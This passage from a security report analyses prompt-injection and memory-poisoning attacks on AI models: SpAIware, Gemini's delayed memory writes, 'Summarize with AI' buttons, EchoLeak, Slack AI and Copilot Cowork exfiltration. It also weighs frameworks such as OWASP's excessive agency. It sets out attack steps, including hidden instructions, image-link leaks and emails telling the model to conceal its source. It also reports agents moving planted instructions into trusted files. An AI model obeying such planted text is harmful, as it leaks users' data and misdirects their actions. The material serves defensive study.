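In June he sent a fuller demonstration, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The planted memory made ChatGPT's macOS app send every later chat to his server by loading an invisible image with the conversation in its address. OpenAI fixed the app in September by blocking this use of images, but Rehberger pointed out that web pages could still plant memories.

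As a defence against this, Gemini generally didn't use its memory tool while processing an untrusted document. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger got around the defence, in an attack he reported to Google in December 2024. His document contained instructions for Gemini to save false facts when the user next answered a question with a word such as "yes". Gemini then saved them as if the user had asked it to. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low.

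Google had already seen the delaying trick in attacks that stole data through image links. According to Techzine, Google restricted the links but did nothing more about the underlying problem. Both companies had closed the outbound channel but left the inbound one open. This stops the theft of chats but not the misdirected invoices, because the assistant sends those emails as part of its normal work.

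### Companies that plant recommendations

The best evidence of real attempts to manipulate assistants' memories comes from ordinary businesses. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to plant recommendations in memory. They came from 31 companies, including one that sold security products. The companies put the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools generate these buttons.

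Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many worked. It says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. A biased recommendation usually does little harm, but Microsoft gives the hypothetical case of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on the advice of an assistant that a button on a blog had influenced weeks earlier. Few people would connect the assistant's advice to the button.

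### How often poisoned memories work

An attack on memory succeeds only if the assistant saves the false memory, a later session retrieves it, and the model acts on it. The most alarming figures usually describe only one of these three stages.

Pulipaka and colleagues measured all three on six models that were current in May 2026. They used another model to refine the hidden text by trial and error. When the models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of false memories about the user's preferences or beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. For false memories designed to trigger actions, the rates ranged from 6.5% for Sonnet to 97% for GPT-5.4. When a later session retrieved such a memory for a related task, the models acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases.

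Over all three stages, the attacks aimed at actions succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated tasks. A cruder attack from earlier research got the two GPT models to save a false memory less than 5% of the time, so the results depend heavily on the attacker's effort.

They also depend on the product. GPT-5.5 saved false memories much less often when Pulipaka and colleagues handled documents and memory in the style of Claude or Gemini. Dash and colleagues give a clearer comparison, because they ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, in two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes:

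| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that wrote to memory | 34% | 67% |
| Written memories that influenced a later session | 17% | 65% |
| Attacks that did both | about 5% | about 43% |

The last row is calculated from the results for each type of attack, weighted equally. Hermes saves more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw, according to Dash and colleagues, searches its memory only when the agent decides to. In some tests they pasted the hostile text next to the user's request, so the rates in real use may differ. But an eightfold gap with the same model is good evidence that the design of a memory feature can change risk a great deal.

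Other tests find that the weakness is widespread. *MemoryDojo* (2026) compares five memory systems and finds that some are more resilient than others but none is invulnerable. In *MemPoison* (2026), poisoned memories moved the answers of ten agents towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. The rates were higher when the false memory came through a tool or another agent than through the user's input.

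A developer's existing tests may miss these risks. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) points out that the main prompt injection benchmarks mostly test a single session, so a good score on them is little evidence that a memory feature is safe.

### OpenClaw's editable files

Peter Steinberger released the agent OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, and by late April 2026 it had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub. It stores its memory in plain text files in the user's home folder. One of these files holds the agent's rules of behaviour, so a hostile message that gets the agent to edit that file can change how it behaves from then on, even after a restart.

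Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) adds that OpenClaw stores web text, the user's commands and add-on output in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry. Li and colleagues say that OpenClaw loads both files at startup, while Dash and colleagues describe a search. Loading them at startup would make a planted instruction harder to avoid.

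An instruction in such a file can also remain after the user switches models. *Bad Memory* (2026) reports tests of two agents that keep their memory in files, using four models. A model that refused to carry out a malicious instruction sometimes still left it in memory, where a cheaper model might follow it if the user later switched. In some cases an agent cleaned up its files or added security rules, but in others it moved a risky instruction into a more trusted place.

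### Is persistence a fourth condition?

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, proposed adding persistent memory to the lethal trifecta as a fourth capability. But data theft requires each of the original three and doesn't require persistence. The attack through GitHub's server needed only one session, so a test that required all four capabilities would have missed it. Palo Alto Networks also calls memory an "accelerant", which is a better description.

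It is hard to find a harm that only memory makes possible. The best candidate is Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT, which could steal what the user typed in later chats, after the assistant had read the hostile page. An attack confined to one session can't do that. But the data was still stolen through an ordinary image link, and blocking the link ended the theft. Biased advice and misdirected payments can also happen within a single session.

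Memory mainly gives an attack more chances to succeed. In the OpenClaw tests, a planted memory influenced 17.4% of related later sessions. If sessions were independent, the probability of it influencing at least one of four would be 1 − 0.826⁴, or about 53%. The true figure is probably lower, because a search that misses the memory once may well miss it again.

Attackers can also spread an instruction across several harmless-looking memories. Some of the harder attacks in *MemPoison* worked only when the agent retrieved several plausible false records together. A filter that checks one document at a time would find little to flag in any of them.

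Persistence therefore works better as a separate criterion than as a fourth leg of the trifecta. Adding memory to an assistant that reads untrusted content may not add a leg to any single session, but the developer should count the legs again across all the sessions that share the memory. If the assistant reads only what its user types, memory gives an outsider almost nothing to exploit.

### Labels, review screens and expiry

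Provenance labels record where each memory came from. Dash and colleagues recommend them because software could then keep memories from untrusted sources out of sessions that can do damage. In the invoice example, the false address would never reach session two. The software has to enforce this because models can mistake a stranger's text for the user's even when it is labeled.

Labels are reliable only if the system correctly records who wrote each piece of text. A summary of a long session mixes sources. The text behind a "Summarize with AI" button arrives as the user's own message, and Gemini saved Rehberger's false facts after the user had said "yes". A stricter rule would bar an assistant from saving anything for the rest of a session once it has read untrusted content. That would have stopped the Gemini attack, but the assistant would also save nothing the user told it while discussing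 a PDF. Rehberger suggests a milder version, in which the user must confirm each new memory.

Developers can also tell the model not to form memories from outside documents. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the best such instructions cut the attack's success rate to almost zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With one set of instructions, the open model Kimi K2.6 saved 6.2% of false memories about preferences and beliefs, but 64.6% against an adapted version of the attack.

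Review screens let users see and delete what an assistant has stored. Gemini also shows a notice when it saves something. In Microsoft 365 Copilot the list is six menu levels down, so few people are likely to check it often. Rehberger's test memories, which recorded the user as 102 years old and a believer in a flat earth, would be easy to spot there, but a new address for the accountant would not. Deleting that address later wouldn't recover invoices already sent to it. Automatic filters are also worse at catching plausible entries. The best of four that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with recognisable patterns, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those disguised as ordinary facts or records.

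Expiry limits how long a planted memory can do harm. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes retention and expiry rules among the controls for sensitive data in an agent's memory. A 30-day limit would have ended the spying on a ChatGPT user after a month, and would keep old personal details from piling up. It would not stop the assistant from using a false address the next morning, and it would delete useful memories along with harmful ones. An agent that revises its own procedures may also keep resetting the time limit on a planted step. Hermes treats each run without errors as confirmation that a procedure works, so the 30 days would have to count from when the outside text first came in, not from the latest edit.

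## OWASP, Google and CoSAI: criteria in security guidance

The trifecta and the Rule of Two are short enough to memorise, but they cover only attacks. Ariel Fogel, who contributes to OWASP's work on AI, treats them as heuristics. He told a conference in June 2026 that attacks had already worked with only two of the properties present, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OWASP and other organisations have published longer guidance that also covers mistakes, credentials and monitoring.

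None of this guidance is law, but a developer could use it to decide when a new feature needs a safety assessment. For example, if an assistant can already read the files in a team's shared folder and a new feature lets it edit them, it has gained the ability to change state under Meta's rule.

### Excessive agency

OWASP has the criterion that fits this case most directly. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a vulnerability that lets a system do damage when its model produces unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever made the model go wrong. A hallucination counts as much as a hostile email. OWASP names three root causes:

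- **Excessive functionality:** a tool can do things the product doesn't need, or a plugin from an early trial is still available to the model.
- **Excessive permissions:** a tool that only reads a database logs in with an account that can also change and delete records, or a tool meant for one user's files can open everybody's.
- **Excessive autonomy:** the system carries out high-impact actions, such as deleting documents, without any independent check.

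In OWASP's example, which resembles the attack on Marvin, an assistant that only needs to summarise email uses a plugin that can also send it. The developer could choose a plugin that only reads email, log in to the mail service with read-only access, or make the user review each draft and press "send". Each fix removes one of the three causes, but only the review depends on someone's attention. OWASP also suggests limiting how fast the plugin can send messages, but only to reduce the damage.

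OWASP's analysis is much finer-grained than the trifecta's, because it looks at each function of a tool and at the account the tool uses. In one example, which nearly matches the shared folder, a developer needs an assistant to read documents but chooses a tool that can also modify and delete them.

However, OWASP's standard is the "minimum necessary" for the system's intended operation, so whether a permission is excessive depends on what the developer intends. Permission to edit files is excessive in a product meant to answer questions about them, but it becomes necessary when the developer launches a file-editing feature, even though a hostile document could do the same damage in both cases. The criterion is therefore good at catching powers that nobody meant to add, but much weaker on those a developer adds on purpose, as in a feature launch.

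The autonomy part still applies to intended functions, since OWASP wants a person to approve high-impact actions even when the product is designed to perform them. OWASP gives examples of "high-impact" actions, such as deleting a user's documents or publishing a post, but doesn't define the term, so the developer has to decide which actions qualify. Rewriting the team's budget probably would, unlike correcting a typo.

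A developer can also test what the assistant does with its permissions. *TrinityGuard* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counts it as excessive agency when an agent modifies files when asked only for information. It runs test cases against each agent, has another model judge the responses, and reports the share without a violation. An assistant that could delete the whole folder but never does so in testing would pass, while OWASP would still object to the unneeded permission. OWASP's approach is safer against an attacker, who may find a case the tests missed.

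### What the 2026 ranking adds

In August 2026 OWASP published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, in which excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. The three causes and the main remedies are unchanged, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

For the first time, OWASP checked its practitioners' vote against a record of incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the vote made up three-quarters of each ranking and the incidents one-quarter. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote and the incidents agreed closely on excessive agency, which is some evidence that harm comes from what products let models do.

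Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams defend against it so hard that few successful attacks reach public databases. That may be true, but the incident count can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if attacks were rare.

A ranking compares risks across all applications, so a developer can't use it to judge whether a particular feature has crossed a risk threshold. Excessive agency also doesn't cover every leak described earlier. OWASP uses a separate category, improper output handling, for images that a chat window fetches automatically. That category fell to tenth place even as OWASP widened its scope.

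Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, thinks OWASP ranks excessive agency too high. He argues in an article by the security company ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting that agency could make the system less secure. He also doubts that anyone can approve an agent in advance, because it generates its behaviour anew in each run.

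If he is right about approval, a safety assessment before launch may have little value, though his objection applies more to behaviour than to permissions, which a reviewer can read before launch. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, points out in the same article that permissions can be deterministic even when the model isn't. For example, the developer can know beforehand which folders the assistant will be able to edit, even though nobody can predict every edit it will make.

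### The agentic list

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Invicti says the 2026 edition of the older list distinguishes a model that works as a component inside an application, which the older list covers, from one that acts, with tools it can invoke, memory between sessions and effects on other systems, which the agentic list covers. An assistant that edits files clearly falls under the agentic list, though it may have done so even before it could edit if it chose which files to open.

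Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, name all ten entries and give real incidents for most of them. At least five bear on the shared folder:

- **Agent goal hijack (ASI01):** instructions hidden in one file make the assistant alter others.
- **Tool misuse (ASI02):** the assistant uses a legitimate editing tool destructively.
- **Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03):** the assistant edits with credentials that reach further than they should.
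- **Memory and context poisoning (ASI06):** false information in a file influences later sessions.
- **Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09):** a convincing explanation gets a person to approve a harmful edit.

Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* says the poisoning entry includes planting false knowledge in the document stores that agents search, with effects that can spread across sessions and agents. When the assistant could only read the folder, a hostile file could mislead it but couldn't spread through it. Once the assistant can write, it may copy the hostile text into other files that colleagues' assistants will later read. Editing shared files therefore gives an assistant something close to memory, even if its developer never built a memory feature.

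If a developer required an assessment for every feature that touches more than a set number of the ten entries, reviewers would get different totals, because the entries overlap. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the GitHub MCP exploit as an example of a supply chain vulnerability (ASI04). But the hostile text in that attack came from a bug report, so goal hijack seems to fit at least as well. In *TrinityGuard*, Wang and colleagues match ASI09 to insufficient monitoring, whereas OWASP's entry is about people trusting an agent too much.

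OWASP presents the list as a "clear starting point" for reducing risk. Its general principle is "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. TechRepublic recommends that organisations use the list to identify possible attacks before deploying any agent. This would require an assessment before the first launch, whatever the agent can do, but it leaves open whether an existing agent needs reassessment when it gains a permission.

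In June 2026, OWASP also published a maturity model for organisations that adopt agents, which it presents as a practical decision tool. Saleme describes its two scales in *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*. One runs from AT0, for AI that staff use without approval, to AT5, for custom agents that the organisation built. The other grades governance from Level 0 (ad hoc) to Level 3, which includes kill switches and live monitoring. An organisation can use the model to see whether its controls have kept up with its agents. But an in-house agent is at AT5 whether it reads files or edits them, so adding file editing wouldn't change its AT level. Saleme criticises the model for not recording who validated an organisation's claims about itself.

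OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had also received the Agent Control Standard, a donated project for enforcing rules while an agent runs. The standard may help a developer restrict the assistant's edits after launch.

### Google's principles and CoSAI

Google's 2025 paper on its approach to agent security starts from two kinds of harm. The first is rogue actions, which are unintended or harmful things an agent does because of an attack or a misunderstanding. The second is sensitive data disclosure, in which the agent reveals private information. Google sets out three principles in response: an agent must have well-defined human controllers, its powers must be limited, and its actions and planning must be observable.

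The obvious danger for the shared folder is a rogue edit. Disclosure is also a danger if the assistant can copy a confidential figure into a file that a supplier can open. The principles lead to useful questions, such as whose instructions the assistant should follow when ten people share the folder, and whether the folder's owner can see which edits the assistant made. But an agent that only reads files also needs controllers, limits and logs, so the principles don't treat the move from reading to editing as a threshold.

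*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) summarises Google's strategy as combining deterministic security measures with defences that rely on a model's reasoning. For the folder, ordinary software could block edits outside certain directories, while a model judged whether a permitted edit looked suspicious. The model could fail in the ways described earlier, but the software would still limit the damage.

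In October 2025, Google expanded its 2023 Secure AI Framework (SAIF), a general guide to securing AI systems, to cover agents. The expansion included the three principles and a map of agent risks with matching controls. A developer can use the map to find controls for rogue actions, but must first decide that the feature deserves a review. Google's advice to Android developers is closer to OWASP's. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* tells them to strictly limit each tool and permission and to require human approval for all high-impact operations.

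Google also gave the data behind its risk map to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group it helped found in 2024. Under CoSAI's July 2025 principles, which resemble Google's, agents should be human-governed and accountable, bounded and resilient, and transparent and verifiable. For the new feature, this would mean naming someone responsible for the assistant, restricting its edits to what its purpose requires, and recording those edits. "Transparent" here mainly means that the people who run the agent can monitor it and investigate incidents.

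### Singapore's capability register

Khoo and colleagues, two of whom work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, propose a more systematic method called the Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) framework. They define a capability as an action that a system can take autonomously with its tools and resources, such as running code or modifying documents. They prefer to assess capabilities rather than tools because many tools can do the same job, and one tool, such as GitHub's MCP server, can do many jobs.

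The framework lists 13 capabilities, including business transactions, computer use and official communication. An organisation builds a risk register by linking each risk to three things:

1. A source, which can be a capability, a component such as memory, or a design choice such as access controls.
2. A way of failing: the agent makes a mistake, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions.
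3. At least one hazard, such as a data breach, a service disruption or the spread of false information.

The register lists three levels of recommended controls for each risk, and organisations must adopt the most basic ones, which Khoo and colleagues call "cardinal". In one of their examples, an agent with the capability "File & Data Management" might mistakenly overwhelm a database with repeated or inefficient queries, affecting the application and its infrastructure.

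An organisation could turn this into a launch rule by requiring an assessment whenever a feature adds a capability. A reviewer comparing capability lists would miss the assistant gaining write access to a folder it could already read, because File & Data Management covers creating, reading, modifying and updating files. The organisation could fix this by splitting the capability into reading and writing. A reviewer might also notice the change under access controls, which the framework treats as part of a system's design.

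Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This limits speculation in the register, but a new kind of feature has no incidents of its own yet, so a reviewer would have to accept evidence from similar features, such as attacks on assistants that write to databases.

### A classification with six axes

ASTELD, the 2026 classification by Li and colleagues, compares whole agent platforms on six axes: architecture, security, tool integration, execution, autonomy and deployment. They applied it to eight platforms and found that each had a different profile, and that none both ran mainly on the user's own machine and had security suitable for a large company.

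Li and colleagues' classification is useful for choosing a platform, but it probably wouldn't change when an assistant gains edit access. They classify each platform mainly by its dominant design, and the assistant can keep the same architecture, tool connections and place of deployment. Its autonomy needn't change either if a person still approves each action.

### One feature under each framework

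The table assumes that the assistant could already read the shared folder and that outsiders can open some of the files.

| Framework | Concern it raises about editing | Recommended response | Publication required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, excessive agency | Excessive if the product only needs to read; otherwise, high-impact edits without approval | Minimum functions and permissions; human approval for high-impact edits | No |
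| OWASP, agentic list | Hijacked goals, misused tools or credentials, poisoned files, misplaced trust | Least agency, restricted privileges, human oversight | No |
| Google's principles and SAIF | Rogue edits; disclosure through files that outsiders can read | Human controllers, limited powers, observable actions | No |
| CoSAI's principles | Edits beyond the assistant's purpose, or that nobody answers for | Accountable people, bounded permissions, monitoring | No |
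| ARC | Risks of File & Data Management, a capability the assistant already had | Entries in the organisation's risk register, with linked controls | No, the register is for the organisation's own use |
| ASTELD | Probably none | None, since it only classifies platforms | No |

### Turning guidance into a trigger

The principles from Google and CoSAI and the agentic list from OWASP are design guidance. They help a developer who has already decided to review a feature, but they don't determine which features need a review. ASTELD is for comparing platforms.

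The most explicit threshold is in another proposal that Khoo and colleagues discuss, Engin and Hand's "dimensional governance". It tracks a system along three axes (decision authority, process autonomy and accountability) and adds controls when the system crosses a critical threshold. Khoo and colleagues find the idea appealing but hard to put into practice, because someone has to quantify each axis and set the thresholds. It isn't obvious, for example, how much decision authority an assistant gains when it can edit a spreadsheet.

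A developer could turn OWASP's three causes into a simpler trigger for assessment by dropping the word "excessive" and checking whether a change adds a function, widens a permission or removes a human check. This doesn't require a score or a judgement about what the product is for. Editing shared files adds a function and widens a permission, so the developer would assess it even though the permission is intended. Removing the approval step later would trigger a second assessment, even with no new tool.

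The drawback is that many features would qualify, including one that lets the assistant change the colour of a calendar entry. The developer could limit full assessments to changes that make a high-impact action possible or let one happen without approval, but would then have to define "high-impact", because OWASP does not. ARC could work similarly, with a new capability as the trigger, provided the organisation treated reading and writing as separate capabilities.

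Under either rule, a developer might have to assess the feature before launch but would not have to publish the result, so the people who share the folder might never see it.

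## Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack AI: the criteria applied at work

A workplace assistant can meet all three conditions of the lethal trifecta just by working as intended. To answer questions about a company, it has to search the company's messages and files, which gives it access to private data. Other people wrote most of what it reads, and some of them may be strangers, since anyone can email an employee. Its answers can include links or images, which can carry data out.

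Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot both use retrieval-augmented generation. Software finds the messages and documents most relevant to the user's question, checks that the user is allowed to read them, and adds them to the context window with the question. The permission check stops the assistant from showing one employee another's private files, but it doesn't cover who wrote an item or whether the text contains instructions for the model.

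### Slack AI and the public channel

Slack, a workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, launched Slack AI on 14 February 2024 as a paid add-on that summarises conversations and answers questions. In its launch post, Slack (2024) said answers would draw on the company's public communications and the user's own conversations. This design includes two elements of the trifecta, access to private data and exposure to untrusted content, if a colleague's message counts as untrusted.

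In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor reported an attack in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*. An employee keeps an API key in a private channel with no other members. The attacker has an account in the same workspace but can't open that channel. He creates a public channel and posts instructions for the model there. Nobody else has to join his channel or know about it, because Slack AI searches all public channels. When the employee asks Slack AI for the key, Slack AI finds both messages and puts them in the same context window. The reply is a fake error message with a link for logging in again. The link's address contains the key, so the attacker receives the key if the employee clicks.

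According to PromptArmor, the attacker could steal anything in a private channel this way without knowing what was there. The reply cited only the employee's own channel, so nothing on the screen pointed to the attacker's message. In a variant that stole no data, a user who asked for a manager's messages got a phishing link. But the attacker needed an account in the workspace, and the victim had to click the link.

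PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August. Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It said the information in PromptArmor's first video came from a public channel, and that letting every member search public channels was "intended behavior". This reasonably explained who may read a public channel, but PromptArmor's complaint was about what someone could do by posting in one.

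PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day. In a short notice, Slack (2024) said that someone with an account in the workspace could have phished users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Slack didn't explain what the patch changed.

### Adding files to the search

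On 14 August, the day of PromptArmor's first report, Slack AI also began using uploaded files in its answers. According to Slack's help page, the change covered most file types and was on by default, though administrators could restrict it.

Until then, the attacker had needed an account. Now an employee might download a PDF with instructions hidden in white text and upload it to Slack, and the attacker would not need access to the workspace. PromptArmor had finished testing before the change and didn't try this, but considered it highly likely to work.

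Under the strict reading of untrusted content, which includes colleagues' messages, Slack AI already had all three legs before it began reading files, so a reviewer who only counted legs would have seen no change. Under the looser reading, which trusts anything written behind the company's login, the files would have completed the trifecta. The strict reading gives the better answer at launch, but it can't be used to detect later changes to a product that already has every leg. The trigger based on OWASP's causes would have flagged this change, because the assistant gained permission to read more.

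Slack later extended its search to outside services, and its instructions for enterprise search list Gmail, Outlook, Microsoft Teams and SharePoint among the sources a company can connect. Connecting email also makes an attack easier, because a stranger can put text in an employee's inbox without anyone uploading it. If an AI answer draws on that inbox, one email may be enough for an attack to succeed, as it was with Microsoft's assistant.

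### What Slack told its customers

By June 2024 Slack had published an engineering post that set out four security principles for Slack AI: customer data stays within Slack's trust boundary, Slack doesn't train language models on it, the assistant uses only data that the user can already see, and Slack's existing security and compliance requirements still apply. The engineers added that only the person who asks can see the answer. Only that person saw it on screen, but a link in the answer could send part of it to someone else. Slack didn't mention prompt injection in this post or the launch post.

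The patch didn't immediately change this. In a later version of its security FAQ, Slack advised users to verify answers by opening the citations, although PromptArmor had shown that these could omit the message that mattered. In January 2026, more than 16 months after the patch, the FAQ still covered permissions, data retention and hallucinations but not prompt injection.

By June 2026, Slack's FAQ listed guardrails that included "context engineering" to reduce the risk of prompt injection and URL filtering to prevent phishing. These two measures closely match the two parts of the 2024 attack. Slack explains in a separate guide that administrators can turn off the content safety filters, which are meant to block "prompt attacks" among other things, while the other guardrails stay on. The guide gives no failure rates for any of these protections.

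### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only people inside the organisation can use it. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could still steal data through it by sending a single email. Aim called the attack EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

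Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives Aim's own account. Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and the attack got past each of them:

| Stage | Leg | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email enters the context window | Untrusted content | A classifier that looks for injections | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
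| Copilot picks out the most sensitive information it can see | Private data | The user's access permissions | The user was entitled to see the information |
| Copilot puts that information into a web address in its reply | Outbound channel | A filter that removes outside links | The filter didn't recognise some less common ways of writing a link |
| The user's screen loads the address as an image | Outbound channel | A content security policy | A Teams service on the approved list would fetch outside addresses on request |
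| The reply leaves out its source | None | Citations | The email asked its reader never to refer to it |

The attacker also had to get Copilot to retrieve the email, which it would do only if the email seemed relevant to the user's question. Aim therefore wrote one long email with sections disguised as guides to subjects such as staff onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each section so that questions on many subjects could lead Copilot to retrieve them. Anyone could send the email. Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the user didn't have to open the email or click a link, though they did have to ask Copilot something.

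Aim knew of no setting or precaution that would have prevented the theft. The attack could take only what was in the context window at the time, such as the conversation so far and the documents Copilot had retrieved. A user who asked about salaries on Monday and a merger on Tuesday might have exposed both, but a single question would not have exposed the whole mailbox.

Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss calls this very slow in Goldman (2025), *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. He says it was partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain an unfamiliar problem to them. Microsoft tried a first fix in April, found further problems in May, and completed the repair on its own servers that month. Aim published on 11 June. Microsoft said its customers were unaffected and didn't need to do anything,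 and Aim knew of no affected customers.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It targeted a real product, but no one is known to have used it against a customer. They also write that such attacks were largely theoretical before EchoLeak, which overlooks the Slack case ten months earlier. Willison (2025) placed EchoLeak in a family of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Aim added an attack in which the victim neither led the assistant to the hostile text nor clicked on anything.

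### What Microsoft documented

In July 2024, six months before Aim's report, Microsoft's documentation listed "blocking prompt injections (jailbreak attacks)" among Copilot's protections. The wording treats the two attacks as one. An administrator who read it would probably have pictured an employee misusing Copilot, and might not have considered an attack through a stranger's email.

GCVE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711*, lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product but gives no version number. Microsoft runs the service, so customers have no installed version to check and must rely on Microsoft's statement that the repair is complete.

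Microsoft became more explicit about prompt injection soon after EchoLeak. In a July 2025 post about its defences, Microsoft (2025) said that an attacker could use indirect injection to steal a user's data or perform unintended actions with the user's credentials. It described classifiers and other model-based measures, but also "deterministic blocking" of known ways to send data out. By December 2025, Microsoft's Copilot documentation had a section on prompt injection that presented some defences as ways to minimise the damage from an attack.

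Microsoft has sometimes made less careful claims. In a November 2025 description of how its Defender security product helps protect Copilot, Microsoft gave hidden instructions in a SharePoint file as an example of an attack. It said that Copilot automatically blocks or ignores malicious content, although EchoLeak had already shown that Copilot sometimes fails to do so.

### Copilot Cowork and messages to oneself

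The original Copilot couldn't send email on its own, according to Reddy and Gujral. Copilot Cowork can, and it can also post in Teams. The May 2026 attack described earlier used messages that Cowork sent to its own user.

In PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the user uploads a skill file found online that has five malicious lines out of 81. When the user asks for a review of the week's work, Cowork loads the skill, collects download links for recent files and posts a Teams message to the user. The message's image URLs contain those links, so the attacker receives them when the user opens the message.

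The links are "pre-authenticated", which means anyone who has one can download the file. Leaking a few hundred characters could give the attacker a whole spreadsheet, so limiting how much data the assistant can send would have offered little protection.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. The sample is small, and an attack that works 55% of the time would succeed in all five trials about 5% of the time. But the same injection also worked when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, a more capable model than some that Cowork chose automatically. Opus searched more thoroughly for recent files, so the attacker received more of them.

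Microsoft told users in its documentation that Cowork would ask for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor found that it didn't ask when the user was the recipient, and that users couldn't change this. The exception makes sense if approval is meant to prevent embarrassing messages to clients, but an administrator who relied on the documentation would have expected human approval at a step where Cowork didn't ask for it. Users are also likely to schedule a weekly review, and the scheduled task could repeat the theft every Friday.

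PromptArmor presented this as a risk of the design and separately reported another flaw to Microsoft. Its article describes no fix from Microsoft but advises administrators to reduce users' permissions and block downloads of sensitive files. Blocking downloads would also stop employees from printing those files or opening them in Word and Excel.

### Applying the criteria on launch day

Slack and Microsoft launched their first assistants before Willison defined the trifecta or Meta published its rule, so neither company could have used these tests under their present names. But the method of attack was already known, because researchers had reported data theft through ChatGPT's replies in April 2023, ten months before Slack AI launched.

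Both Slack AI and the original Copilot would have failed the trifecta test and the Rule of Two, but only if the reviewer recognised links or images in a reply as an outbound channel.

Both tests would have flagged Cowork without showing what was new, because Copilot already had all three elements of the lethal trifecta. The OWASP-based trigger works better here because it captures Cowork's new ability to send messages, in one case without human approval.

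Microsoft evidently already knew about the risk that the trifecta test identifies, since it had built an injection classifier, a link filter and an image policy to stop outsiders from using injected text to send data out. The test would have added a reason to doubt that these filters were enough. If failing it had also required Microsoft to publish an assessment, customers could have learned about the exposure before Aim found a way to exploit it.

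### Flaws and exposure

Microsoft can patch the specific failures in EchoLeak by making its filter recognise every form of link and stopping the Teams service from passing requests to untrusted servers. It could also require Cowork to get approval before messaging its own user, or stop Teams and Outlook from loading outside images in messages that Cowork writes.

Even after these repairs, outsiders' text and internal documents still share a context window, which Gruss considers the basic design flaw. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside email apart from internal documents, for example by placing it between tags and telling the model never to follow instructions inside them. Tags alone work only if the model follows that rule. Stricter separation would be more reliable, but Copilot could then no longer compare a supplier's email with the contract it refers to, and companies buy it for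 tasks like this. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches included options to keep external communications out of some tasks, so customers may be able to choose stricter separation for those tasks.

Even with every outbound channel closed, an email like Aim's, disguised as a guide to the company's leave policy, could lead the assistant to give an employee a wrong answer about their leave.

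Microsoft has since published more Copilot flaws that could disclose information. One, described in *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, required no action from customers. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dated 4 June, attributes another to "command injection" by an unauthorised attacker. That description is too short for a customer to tell whether Microsoft had fixed an ordinary software bug or another way for a stranger's text to control the assistant.

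## Agentic browsers: Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Atlas

Once the user logs in to a few websites, a browser that acts for its user meets nearly every criterion described so far. The logins give it access to sensitive systems and to private data, such as email and bank statements. It reads any page the user opens, including comments and adverts that strangers wrote. It can send data out by requesting any web address, and it can submit forms to send messages, buy things and change settings. It therefore has all three properties in Meta's rule.

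A company that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot can at least list the services it has connected. But a browser agent gains access to each new service its user signs in to, even if the developer hasn't added any feature.

### Why the rules that separate websites don't help

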